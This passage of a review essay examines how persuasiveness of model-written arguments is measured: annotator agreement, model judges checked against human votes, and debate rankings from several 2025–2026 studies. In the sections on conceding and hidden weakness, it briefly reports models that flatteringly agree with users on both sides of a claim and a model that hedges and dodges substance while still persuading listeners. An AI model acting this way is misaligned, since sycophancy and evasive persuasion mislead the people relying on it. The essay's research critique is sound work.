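Suppose that annotators' errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the real differences between texts vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, alpha is 1.56 / 2.56 = 0.61. If they vary by only 0.5 points, alpha is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. The same annotators, judging equally carefully, could therefore produce either value.

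The paired texts differed more in Persuasive-Pairs than in the 2026 study. In Persuasive-Pairs, models were told to change how persuasive a text sounded, and annotators called 69% of the differences moderate or heavy. In the 2026 study, the two requests differed by a word, and the model often produced nearly the same message twice. Comparisons within Persuasive-Pairs are stronger evidence than comparisons between the studies, because the question, scale and selection rules are the same. In Persuasive-Pairs, agreement was higher for the less persuasive rewrites, which differed more clearly from their originals.

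Elaraby and colleagues saw the same thing in a trial for their study of how models justify choices between arguments. Workers agreed perfectly when two justifications differed greatly in length and detail, but alpha was 0.55 when the lengths were similar. The trial had only ten pairs, so the exact figures mean little. Their main study, which had an alpha of 0.56, used texts from nine models of very different ability. Newer models differ less in how well they write, so studies comparing them will probably contain more pairs like the two messages about the garden.

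These results make similarity between the texts a likely cause of the low agreement in 2026, but they don't show how much of the gap it explains. The later of the two studies by Pauli and colleagues also used different questions and a shorter scale, and it had no rule for rejecting answers. Each of these differences could have lowered alpha, and the published figures can't separate their effects.

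## The STATe-of-Thoughts study: 56% agreement and the use of model judges

Collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, so researchers who need thousands of comparisons often use a model judge, a language model that answers in place of annotators, and check its answers against people's on a small sample. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check on arguments for banning single-use plastics. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, agreed with the majority of annotators on 72% of pairs, while two annotators agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Most of the difference arises because the first figure compares the judge with a majority and the second compares two individuals, so it does not show that the model predicts people's preferences better than people do.

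### Fifty pairs of arguments for a ban

STATe-of-Thoughts is a method for controlling how a language model writes. The model builds an argument in three steps, and before each step a second model picks a subtopic and a structure for it. If the second model picks "success of existing bans" and "exemplification", that step has to open with "For example" and might describe California's ban. The method records every choice, so researchers can look for the combinations that produce strong arguments.

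To find these, Bamberger and colleagues needed a score for each argument. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, wrote 5,000 arguments for the plastics ban. GPT-5-mini compared the arguments in 50,000 random pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn GPT-5-mini's choices into scores.

People judged 50 pairs, which the researchers selected by the gap between the two arguments' scores. The gap was below 1 in 17 pairs, between 1 and 2 in 17, and at least 2 in 16. On the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 1 means the judge should pick the higher-scoring argument 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

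Participants on Prolific each read ten pairs and chose the more persuasive argument, with no ties allowed. Each pair appeared in two versions of the survey, with the order switched. As a check, two extra pairs matched a top-ranked argument with a deliberately spoiled one, and about 6% of participants failed at least one. The final sample of 288 people gave about 58 votes per pair, far more than in the earlier studies.

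The published alpha is 0.118, and the shortcut for balanced forced choices predicts 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12. One person's choice was therefore hard to predict from another's, but the group's preferences were predictable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average gives 0.89 for 58 people, so another 58 people would probably divide in much the same way on most pairs. If a judge predicts the group's preferences badly, the low alpha doesn't excuse it.

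### Agreeing with the majority and agreeing with a person

On average, 65.2% of participants sided with the majority on a pair. Suppose every pair split in exactly this way. Two random participants agree if both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which happens with probability

0.652² + 0.348² = 0.546

The measured 56.0% is slightly higher because some pairs were more lopsided than others.

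If the judge were just another participant, it would match the majority on 65% of pairs but another participant on only 55%, because combining many votes cancels out individual quirks. A judge can therefore agree with the majority more often than people agree with each other without being more perceptive than they are.

Bamberger and colleagues compare the judge's 72.0% with the 56.0%, but the fair comparison is with 65.2%. The judge's lead is then about seven points, which could easily be luck with only 50 pairs. It matched the majority on 36 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%. GPT-5-mini is clearly better than guessing, but it may be no better than a typical participant.

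The other fair comparison is between the judge and single participants. The paper doesn't report this agreement rate directly, but its published figures, including a correlation of 0.493 between the judge's choices and the share of people who preferred each argument, imply that the judge agreed with a random participant about 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and always picking the majority's choice would give 65%, the highest rate possible. The judge is about three fifths of the way from guessing to that maximum, and a typical participant, at 56%, is about two fifths of the way.

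### Leaving one annotator out

The paper also uses a test that Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed in 2025 to decide whether a model can replace human annotators.

1. Remove one participant from the group.
2. For each pair that this participant judged, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as the participant.
3. Calculate the share who gave the same answer as the judge.
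4. Count a success for the judge if its share is at least as high.

The full test then checks for each participant whether the judge's lead is statistically significant. Ten pairs per person are far too few for that, so Bamberger and colleagues reported only the overall success rate, called the advantage probability, which was 0.841.

This figure counts ties as successes, and a tie occurs whenever the judge and the participant chose the same argument, so the judge beats people less often than five times out of six. A coin toss would match the participant half of the time. In the other half, it would succeed whenever the participant was in the minority, which is 34.8% of the time. Its advantage probability would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.348 = 0.67.

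The table compares GPT-5-mini with three imaginary judges, assuming for these three that every pair splits 65.2 to 34.8.

| Judge | Matches the majority | Matches a random participant | Advantage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| One more participant | 65% | 55% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | about 59% | 0.84 |
| Always picks the majority's choice | 100% | 65% | 1.00 |

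GPT-5-mini scores somewhat above an ordinary participant and well below the best possible judge on all three measures. But all three use the same 50 pairs, so they are not independent evidence. If a few of those pairs happened to suit GPT-5-mini, all three figures would be too high.

### Why larger score gaps did not bring more agreement

People should agree more when one argument is much better than the other. In this study they mostly didn't.

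| | Gap below 1 | Gap of 1 to 2 | Gap of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share in the majority | 67.2% | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| Agreement between two participants | 58.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.164 | 0.031 | 0.160 |
| Pairs where the judge matched the majority | 12 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 12 of 16 |

Participants agreed as much on the pairs that the judge had scored as nearly equal as on those it had scored as far apart. In the middle group they hardly agreed at all. (If 58 people all tossed coins, the larger side would still have about 55% of the votes on average, so 59.3% is not much of a majority.)

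Agreement most likely did not rise with the score gap because the scores came from GPT-5-mini. A wide gap means that GPT-5-mini consistently scored one argument higher, but people may not care about whatever led it to do so. In the IBM study, where agreement did rise with the gap, the scores came from human annotators, so a wide gap was evidence that people saw a difference.

The judge's scores may well depend on length. On the plastics topic, an argument's length alone explained 48% of the variation in its score. Across the paper's five topics, which were scored using three different model judges, the share ranged from 48% to 63%. Bamberger and colleagues control for length when they analyse the scores, but they don't describe matching the 50 pairs for length or report how often people chose the longer argument. If length affected people's choices less than it affected the judge's scores,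 many of the wide score gaps would reflect differences that mattered little to people.

The dip in the middle may be partly due to chance, since a few unusual pairs can move an average over 17 pairs. The arguments were also very similar, because the same model wrote all of them for the same side of the same question, so even the arguments the judge rated highest may not have stood out much to a reader.

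### A judge compared with single workers

The earliest tests of language models as judges of argument quality gave mixed results. According to Ocampo and colleagues, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3 and PaLM 2 could assess some aspects of quality well. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was worse at ranking arguments than programs trained specially for the task. All three language models are now long out of date.

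Ocampo and colleagues also tested their twelve models on Gienapp and colleagues' corpus, Webis-ArgQuality-20. The models answered "A", "B" or "Tie" for 13,952 pairs on each of the corpus's three dimensions of quality. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, first received three example judgments for each topic. In 52.9% of cases, it gave the same answer as the one worker who had judged the pair.

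The paper reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, but that can't be right, because it also reports a kappa of 0.41 to 0.44 for a baseline that always gives the most common answer and 0.29 for random answers. Kappa corrects for chance, so both should be close to zero. Recalculating from the published answer counts gives Llama a kappa of about 0.19. Llama's raw agreement with the workers was also only six points higher than the baseline's 46.9%.

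Llama and GPT-5-mini may be about equally good judges, even though Llama's kappa of 0.19 looks much worse than GPT-5-mini's 72% agreement. Llama's kappa measures agreement with one worker, who may have had unusual taste or been careless, while GPT-5-mini's 72% measures agreement with the majority of 58 people. GPT-5-mini's estimated agreement with a single participant is 59%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.18. If Gienapp and colleagues had collected 58 judgments per pair, Llama's agreement might well have looked as high as GPT-5-mini's.

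Combining many judgments into a ranking also removes some of the noise. Ocampo and colleagues calculated Bradley-Terry scores from Llama's choices and from the workers' choices, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.47. Comparing rankings is a more useful test than measuring agreement on single pairs, as the results for Mistral-22B show. Given no examples, that model answered "B" for about 90% of pairs, yet its published kappa was 0.38. Its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the human one, because a judge that nearly always picks the second argument provides almost no information about which arguments are good.

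Nor does a stable answer mean a good one. Ocampo and colleagues ran every model three times, and several of the small models gave exactly the same answers each time. One of them, Mistral-7B, did so while answering "Tie" for 92% of the pairs on logical quality, after instructions to think step by step. (Identical answers on all 13,952 pairs are surprising, because the researchers used a setting at which answers normally vary. The runs may have shared a random seed.)

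Llama agreed with the workers about equally often on all three dimensions, between 52.8% and 53.0%. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that none of the dimensions was harder to judge than the others. Another possible explanation is that Llama, the workers or both were judging overall quality each time, whatever the question. The basic instructions differed by only one word (whether an argument was "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger), and the researchers acknowledge that a model may have let one dimension influence another. Comparing each worker's or model's answers across the three questions would show whether the three judgments were separate.

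### A judge compared with experts

Crowdsourced workers may agree so little because they have no training in judging arguments and little reason to try hard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead asked ten experts, AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, to judge research proposals in their own field. These proposals differ from arguments about public policy, but in both cases the judge has to choose the better of two model-written texts without an answer key.

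Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time.

Discussion did not generally help either, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It rose to 68% only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. When that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, agreement was 83%, but in only 18 comparisons. In the much larger sample of proposals that answered different questions, requiring the same gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%. Gaps in the researchers' own scores therefore predicted how much people would agree,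 unlike gaps in GPT-5-mini's scores.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct these mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Careful researchers can disagree about these indefinitely. If arguments about a plastics ban divide people for similar reasons, paying annotators more or screening them better would remove only part of the disagreement.

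The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs. The label for each pair is the preference of a single researcher who was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first one, and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the label 77% of the time, and 83% of the time for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

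Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the models tested in August 2026, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst model about 41%. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the differences between models are uncertain, but Fable 5 was clearly behind the experts. It improved with more time to reason, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

One cause of the models' errors was the question that had prompted each proposal. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often still chose the proposal with the better answer. This hardly matters for the 74 pairs whose proposals answer different questions, and Fable 5 was right on 69% of them. If its overall 60% comes from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answer the same question.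 That is far worse than guessing, so Fable 5 must have had a consistent preference that the researchers did not share. Across the models, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had much opportunity to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning. The estimated 77% therefore applies to quick expert judgment, and both experts and models might do better with more time.

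### Validating a judge against a divided majority

GPT-5-mini appears to do about as well as people at judging arguments, while Fable 5 appears to do much worse than people at judging research proposals. Fable 5 is the stronger model, so the difference probably has more to do with the tests. TASTE kept only pairs on which a second expert would usually agree with the first, so a poor judge can score well below the experts. Bamberger and colleagues kept pairs regardless of how people judged them, and participants agreed so little that matching human performance is a low standard, which a judge could meet without predicting people's choices well.

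Like any win rate, a 65% majority may also combine the choices of groups with different tastes. A judge that always sided with the larger group would then match every majority choice while always misjudging what the smaller group preferred. Asking participants about their own views could have helped show whether such groups existed, but the survey's twelve questions were apparently the ten pairs and two attention checks.

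The validation also covers only one of the five topics and one of the three judges. For an argument to abolish standardised testing or tax meat, the scores come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Bamberger and colleagues did not compare either with people. They point out, correctly, that their method can learn to predict any consistent set of preferences, human or not. So their main result, that the order of a writer's choices helps to predict the score, doesn't depend on the human study, although their claim that the method finds more persuasive arguments does.

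To test that claim, the study used the judge's scores to predict which untried combinations of subtopics and structures would work best, and had the model write new arguments using those combinations. GPT-5-mini preferred these to arguments of the same length with random combinations in 78.7% of comparisons. No people took part in this test. If a random participant agrees with the judge 59% of the time, people would choose the new arguments in only about 55% of comparisons (0.787 × 0.59 + 0.213 × 0.41).

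Even that estimate may be too high. The 50 validation pairs came from the original pool of arguments, but the method selected the new arguments for features that the judge rates highly. Where the judge's ratings differ from people's, such a search will tend to find arguments that only the judge rates highly. On the other hand, controlling for length may have removed the judge's worst bias, in which case people might like the new arguments more than estimated. The researchers collected 2,880 human judgments to validate the judge. The same number of judgments comparing new arguments with random ones would have been enough to detect a 55% preference directly.

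## The PERSUASIO debates: stable rankings, divided annotators and logical strength

The plastics study asked 58 people about each pair of arguments, but ranking writers rather than individual texts takes far fewer votes per pair. Robinson and colleagues asked seven people about each pair of debate excerpts. These annotators often disagreed, but their combined votes ranked 22 debaters in nearly the same order whether the annotators were men or women, left-wing or right-wing.

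The study, from August 2026, also ranked the same debaters by who won under formal rules. The two rankings were very different. Language models took the top nine places in the annotators' ranking, while a human came first in the formal one. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models sounded more persuasive than their logic justified. The annotators' ranking is a reliable record of what people preferred, but the formal ranking is too weak to support that conclusion.

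### Twenty-two debaters and one topic

Robinson and colleagues built a program called PERSUASIO to run written debates between people, language models or one of each. Every debate was about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. One side argued from the left and the other from the right, in turns of up to five sentences.

The 13 human debaters were computer science students at the University of Liverpool, who didn't know whether their opponent was a person. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, all of which newer models have long since overtaken. Each model competed in three versions:

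- The basic version wrote its whole reply in one go.
- The multi-step version drafted three sentences for every type of reply that the rules allowed, then picked the most persuasive ones.
- The retrieval version did the same, but also looked up left-wing or right-wing arguments in a collection from the same team's earlier study, *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026).

This gave nine model debaters. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between models, 36 between a human and a model, and 12 between humans.

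Annotators read two four-turn excerpts from different debates, not whole debates, and decided in which one Speaker A was more persuasive or called the two equal. Speaker A argued for the same political side in both excerpts. The 22 debaters form 231 pairs, and Robinson and colleagues sampled six pairs of excerpts for each pair of debaters, or 1,386 in total. Seven annotators judged each pair of excerpts, which gave 9,702 judgments from 3,234 people, who judged three pairs each.

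Krippendorff's alpha was 0.188 for the choice of speaker, so one annotator's choice was of little use in predicting another's. For annotators' confidence, rated on a five-step scale, alpha was only 0.04. This is partly because the researchers used nominal alpha, which treats a one-step difference as complete disagreement. But the result also suggests that few pairs were easy for everyone.

Robinson and colleagues interpret the low agreement as a sign that persuasiveness is subjective, not as noise. The data can't settle which it is, because three judgments per person are too few to distinguish a consistent but unusual taste from careless clicking.

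### Why the ranking is stable

Each debater met 21 others and received 42 votes in each pairing, or 882 votes in total. If the votes are independent, the random error in a debater's share of them is at most

√(0.25 / 882) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. As with the messages for women and men, small preferences become clear in the totals. A debater whom people prefer 55% of the time will almost always finish above one whom they prefer 45% of the time.

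The votes are not quite independent, because seven people judged each pair of excerpts. If their answers correlate at 0.188, the error grows by a factor of √(1 + 6 × 0.188), or about 1.46, to 2.5 points, which is still small.

The result for a single pair of excerpts is much less reliable. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of creative writing, warns that when agreement is near chance, a majority vote mostly reflects who happened to be in the sample. Seven votes with an alpha of 0.188 have an estimated reliability of about 0.62, which is good enough when results are added across many pairs but a poor basis for deciding which of two speeches was better.

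The exact order of debaters with similar scores is also uncertain. On a scale where the top debater scores 1 and the bottom one 0, the second scored 0.988. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change first place on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The study removed the most influential votes, so this is a worst case, but it shows how little can separate the leaders in a Bradley-Terry ranking. The gap between the models and the humans in PERSUASIO is more secure, since the lowest model scored 0.742 and the highest human 0.654.

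The larger uncertainty comes from how few debates each student took part in. Robinson and colleagues say about six, but 36 debates with one human and 12 with two leave only 60 places for 13 students, fewer than five each. Each student's excerpts appeared in 126 comparisons, so annotators must have seen the same few exchanges many times. The ranking would probably stay nearly the same if another 3,000 annotators judged these excerpts, but another week of debates might change it considerably, at least among the humans.

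### Politics, age and gender

Robinson and colleagues also ranked the debaters separately for each group of annotators. The table shows how many of the 231 pairs of debaters each group ordered differently from the annotators as a whole, and from the formal ranking. Two random rankings would differ on about 115 pairs.

| Group | Judgments | Pairs ordered differently from all annotators | Pairs ordered differently from the formal ranking |
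|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,580 | 6 | 90 |
| Left-leaning | 4,773 | 7 | 87 |
| Men | 4,095 | 11 | 81 |
| Centre | 3,582 | 8 | 88 |
| Age 31–40 | 2,943 | 13 | 83 |
| Age 18–30 | 2,322 | 10 | 90 |
| Age 41–50 | 2,037 | 18 | 82 |
| Age 51–60 | 1,425 | 19 | 83 |
| Right-leaning | 1,341 | 25 | 69 |
| Age 61–70 | 795 | 24 | 100 |
| Age 70+ | 174 | 51 | 93 |

All the groups produced similar rankings, so differences in politics, age or gender can't explain much of the disagreement between individuals, most of which must have been within groups.

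The comparison inflates agreement for the larger groups. Women cast 58% of the votes, so their ranking is compared with one based mostly on their own votes. Smaller groups overlap less with the total and have more random error, and agreement in the table closely follows group size. Agreement seems to fall with age, but so does the number of judgments. The oldest group cast only about 16 votes per debater, which gives an error of up to 13 points.

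Right-leaning annotators came closest to the formal ranking. Robinson and colleagues cautiously suggest that this group may give more weight to logic and less to style. But by the same reasoning, people aged 61 to 70 would care less about logic, which is implausible, because they differed from the formal ranking on 12 more pairs than annotators as a whole did. A researcher could test whether the right-leaning result is more than chance by drawing random sets of 1,341 judgments from the whole pool and counting how often they come equally close.

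### A preference that everyone shares

Similar rankings from every group don't show that the annotators were measuring argument quality, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share. If 60% of people prefer the more polished of two equally good speeches, that speech will get about 60% of the votes, whether 882 people vote or 10,000 do.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that votes alone can't reveal a bias of this kind. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that each annotator adds a personal bonus to any text with a certain feature, such as greater length. If annotators have enough comparisons in common, their votes show whose bonus is larger. But the votes can't show the size of the average bonus, because they are equally likely whether texts with the feature are better by some amount or every annotator overrates them by that amount.

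In PERSUASIO, the feature could be language models' fluent style. The votes could show that one annotator likes this style more than another, but not how much of the models' lead comes from style and how much from better arguments. Recruiting annotators more carefully is unlikely to help much either. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, attributes many length and formatting biases to the way people judge rather than to annotators' mistakes.

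There is some direct evidence that people can fail to notice when an argument has less substance. In the spoken conversations described in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a model hedged more, changed the subject more and engaged less with the substance when it had to defend a position it was less inclined to hold. People still found its arguments about as persuasive.

Testing for a shared bias requires a standard that doesn't come from the annotators. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. When experienced lawyers compared the documents in pairs, their ranking correlated with the intended order at 0.908 on average, compared with 0.150 for checklist scoring. This is good evidence that comparisons can detect quality, although the better documents may also have looked more polished.

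### Losing under formal rules

Robinson and colleagues took their outside standard from formal theories of debate. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) treats a debate as a game with a fixed set of moves, and gives the example of a dispute about a car. Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and Paul replies that it has an airbag. Olga concedes this but claims that the car is still unsafe, since newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that the reports exist, but objects that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then mentions the car's high top speed, and Paul retracts his original claim.

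This exchange contains five of the six moves: making a claim, challenging one, giving reasons, conceding and retracting. The sixth is asking for the other person's opinion. Under the rules, each person also has a list of commitments, which are the statements they have publicly accepted. Claims, reasons and concessions add to the list, and retractions remove items from it. A commitment doesn't have to be a belief. Prakken's example is defendants who maintain their innocence in court while knowing they are guilty.

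In PERSUASIO, a debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting their own. Olga could concede the point about the airbag without losing, because it was only a premise, but Paul's retraction ended the debate. If neither debater gives up within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a human takes part, the program records a draw and gives each side half a win.

The formal ranking therefore measures how well debaters get others to concede or retract without doing so themselves. The program checks which types of reply are allowed and tracks commitments, but it never checks whether the reasons support the claim. A debater with bad arguments can lose only by conceding or retracting. Prakken points out that in some systems players can avoid defeat by challenging premises forever.

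He also describes a rule under which each move stands until the other side successfully attacks it, and an attack succeeds only if it stands itself. Olga is then ahead as soon as Paul has no answer to the point about speed, whether or not he admits it. This is closer to what most people mean by winning on logic, although someone would still have to decide whether a car's speed is a good reason to call it unsafe.

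### Comparing the two rankings

The table gives each model's place in the annotators' ranking, followed by its place in the formal one.

| Model | Basic | Multi-step | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3rd, 4th | 5th, 11th | 1st, 13th |
| Grok 3 | 9th, 12th | 4th, 3rd | 2nd, 14th |
| Mistral Medium | 8th, 2nd | 7th, 8th | 6th, 5th |

A student, Human_10, came first in the formal ranking but 15th in the annotators' ranking. Human_4, the human the annotators ranked highest, was 10th in their ranking and 20th in the formal one. The paper's text reports six humans in the formal top ten, but its table shows five: Human_10, Human_2, Human_8, Human_5 and Human_9. Humans make up 13 of the 22 debaters, so a random order would put about six of them in the top ten.

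Humans also took all of the last eight places. The nine models had an average place of 8.0, compared with 13.9 for the humans. The model ranked higher in 90 (77%) of the 117 possible pairs of a model and a human. Models ranked higher in all 117 pairs in the annotators' ranking, so their lead is smaller here. But Robinson and colleagues also describe humans as showing "the opposite pattern" to the models, which the table doesn't support, because the typical model beat the typical human in both rankings.

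This is also the only thing on which the two rankings clearly agree. Of the 78 pairs of humans, the rankings put exactly half in the same order, as expected by chance. Of the 36 pairs of models, they agree on 14. Over all 231 pairs they agree on 143, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.24. Two unrelated orders would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% to 12% of the time, depending on the measure used. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests and call their study exploratory.

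Among the human debaters, the lack of agreement between annotators' votes and debate wins could mean that people who sound persuasive are no better at winning debates, but random error could easily produce it too. A share of wins from five debates has an error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about two for the annotators' votes. If 13 equally good debaters each have five debates, the chance that at least one wins all five is about one in three, so Human_10 may have been lucky.

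Many pairs of debaters also never met. The nine models form only 36 pairs, and there were 36 debates between a model and a human and 12 between humans, so at most 84 of the 231 possible pairings took place. No version of Mistral Medium debated a human, and Robinson and colleagues advise caution about the basic version's second place. They still consider the data sufficient because they have more than n ln n comparisons, which is about 68 for 22 debaters. But this formula describes how the required number of comparisons grows with n and doesn't give an exact minimum. It also assumes randomly chosen pairs, whereas three quarters of these debates were between models.

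Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence for their conclusion. All three models did better with annotators in the retrieval version than in the basic one, but worse under the formal rules. Each model debater also had at least 30 debates if the schedule was balanced. The claim that the additions consistently made models more persuasive is slightly overstated, since GPT-4o's multi-step version ranked below its basic one.

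Even here, something other than weaker logic could also explain the result. The multi-step and retrieval versions generated concessions and retractions as candidate replies whenever the rules allowed them. The component that chose between candidates was instructed to treat these as the least persuasive moves, but these versions still had more chances to choose one by mistake than a basic version, which had to come up with a concession on its own.

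### Models that decide when they have lost

In debates between models, each model also judged whether it had conceded or retracted its own claim. Robinson and colleagues chose this because human debaters notice for themselves when they have lost. The researchers acknowledge that some models may concede too readily and others too rarely.

Evidence from other studies makes this a serious problem. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user argue for a claim in one conversation and against it in another. Across 38 topics, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up agreeing with the user both times on 7.9% of topics, and Llama 4 Maverick on 94.7%. Grok 4.2 (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (76.3%) and Mistral Large 3 (89.5%) also gave in often. These three come from the companies represented in PERSUASIO and are newer than the models that debated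 there. The models in this study had no position to defend, so they probably gave in more easily. In the debates in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), o3-mini and a large Qwen model almost never changed sides.

How readily a model gives in is also partly separate from how well it persuades. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), some of the most persuasive models were also among the easiest to persuade. Such a model would do well with annotators but badly in PERSUASIO's formal ranking, even if its logic were no worse than that of other models.

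Models' confidence also doesn't reliably fall when a debate is going badly for them. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions and privately estimate their chances of winning after each speech. Average confidence rose from 73% to 83% over the debate. In 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

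The side a model has to defend also matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models that had to defend a falsehood conceded in 11.0% of conversations with people who disagreed from the start. Nearly half of all model concessions came from a single puzzle about a sourdough starter, where models on the false side conceded 54% of the time. Conceding there was logical, but PERSUASIO's rules would count it as a loss, while a model that ignored the arithmetic could still win.

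Robinson and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect concessions in debates with a human. They tested it on 60 sentences, and its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, was only about 0.6 out of 1. Most of the errors came from confusing challenges with ordinary questions, which can't end a debate. Without those two types, the score was still only about 0.75. A second check, on whether the speaker had conceded the opponent's original claim, should have caught some false concessions, but they report no accuracy figure for it.

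The two rankings are also based on different material. The formal result depends on the whole debate, while annotators saw only four turns, about half of them Speaker A's. They couldn't tell if a speaker had contradicted a statement made before those turns or gave up after them. Some of the gap between the rankings may therefore come from what the annotators didn't see rather than from a preference for style over logic.

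Robinson and colleagues have published the transcripts and the judgments, so other researchers can test these explanations. They could have independent judges apply Prakken's other rule to the same 192 debates, and have new annotators read some of the debates in full. If the models' lead over the humans shrank in the judges' results but not in the annotators', the claim that annotators reward style over logic would be much better supported.

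## Oxford-style debates: judging clarity and accuracy separately from persuasiveness

The PERSUASIO annotators gave one verdict on each pair of excerpts, so their votes can't show whether they were responding to style or substance. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people about each quality separately, using 100 debates between a language model and 20 experienced human debaters. Raters found the model clearer than the humans but about equally convincing, so they distinguished clarity from persuasiveness. Accuracy seems to be much harder to judge separately, because people overlook errors in confident writing.

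### A clearer debater with an average record

In an Oxford-style debate, one side argues for a motion and the other against it. These debates had six turns each. Five raters judged an anonymised version of every debate, named a winner and gave scores from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality. They also recorded their own stance on the motion before and after the debate.

The model, Llama 3.1 405B, had a win rate of 51.2%. This is probably a share of votes, since five raters judged each of 100 debates, and 256 of the 500 votes is exactly 51.2%. The margin of error is at least 4.4 percentage points, and would be about ten if raters of the same debate always agreed. The model was roughly as good as its average opponent, but may have been somewhat better or worse.

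It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by mean score, which sounds better than winning half of the votes. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same as they did on most of the substantive dimensions, including convincingness, evidence and originality. If the mean weights all 11 dimensions equally, formality counts as much as evidence, and a polished debater can rank high without winning more often. The humans' ranks are also uncertain, because each human had only about five of the 100 debates.

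The model's advantage in clarity did not make it more convincing overall. This fits the earlier results on web arguments, where workers often rejected the argument that experts had rated clearer. Clarity could still help in a single debate when the two cases are otherwise equally strong. A researcher could check this by counting how often the side with the higher clarity score won.

The evidence score measures how good a speech's evidence looks to the rater, so a speech that cites an invented statistic can still score highly. The score is easy to misread as a measure of accuracy.

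Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the win rate is weak evidence about current models. Hackenburg (2026) previewed newer experiments with frontier systems in a March talk in Cambridge, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*

### Raters who moved towards the winner

The raters' own views tended to shift towards the side they named as the winner, whether a human or the model had argued it. The obvious explanation is that the arguments changed the raters' minds, and they then picked the side that had persuaded them.

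But the verdict may also have changed the rater's stance. A rater who opposed the motion but has just said that the case for it won may feel inconsistent reporting the same opposition as before, and soften it a little. In the choice blindness experiments, people argued for positions they had never taken because a form showed those positions as their own answers, so a verdict they really gave could easily influence their opinion. Liking one speaker's manner may also have affected both answers.

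Measuring raters' stance before and after a debate doesn't show whether the change in stance led to the verdict or the verdict led to the change, because raters give both the verdict and their second stance after the debate. A better design would ask only half of the raters to name a winner. If the other half moved just as far towards the side that won the vote, naming a winner didn't cause the shift. If they moved less, naming a winner caused part of the shift among the raters who did so.

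### Suspecting that a debater is an AI

Belluzzo and colleagues hid the debaters' identities, but raters can still guess them from clues such as very formal prose. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) tested whether this matters. They used 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. They turned the transcripts into audio with two similar male voices so that the quality of the writing would count for less. Fifteen listeners, in three groups of five, heard the debates.

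| What the group knew | Reported changing position |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 62.0% |
| At least one debater was an AI, but not which | 34.1% |
| Exactly which debaters were AIs | 34.9% |

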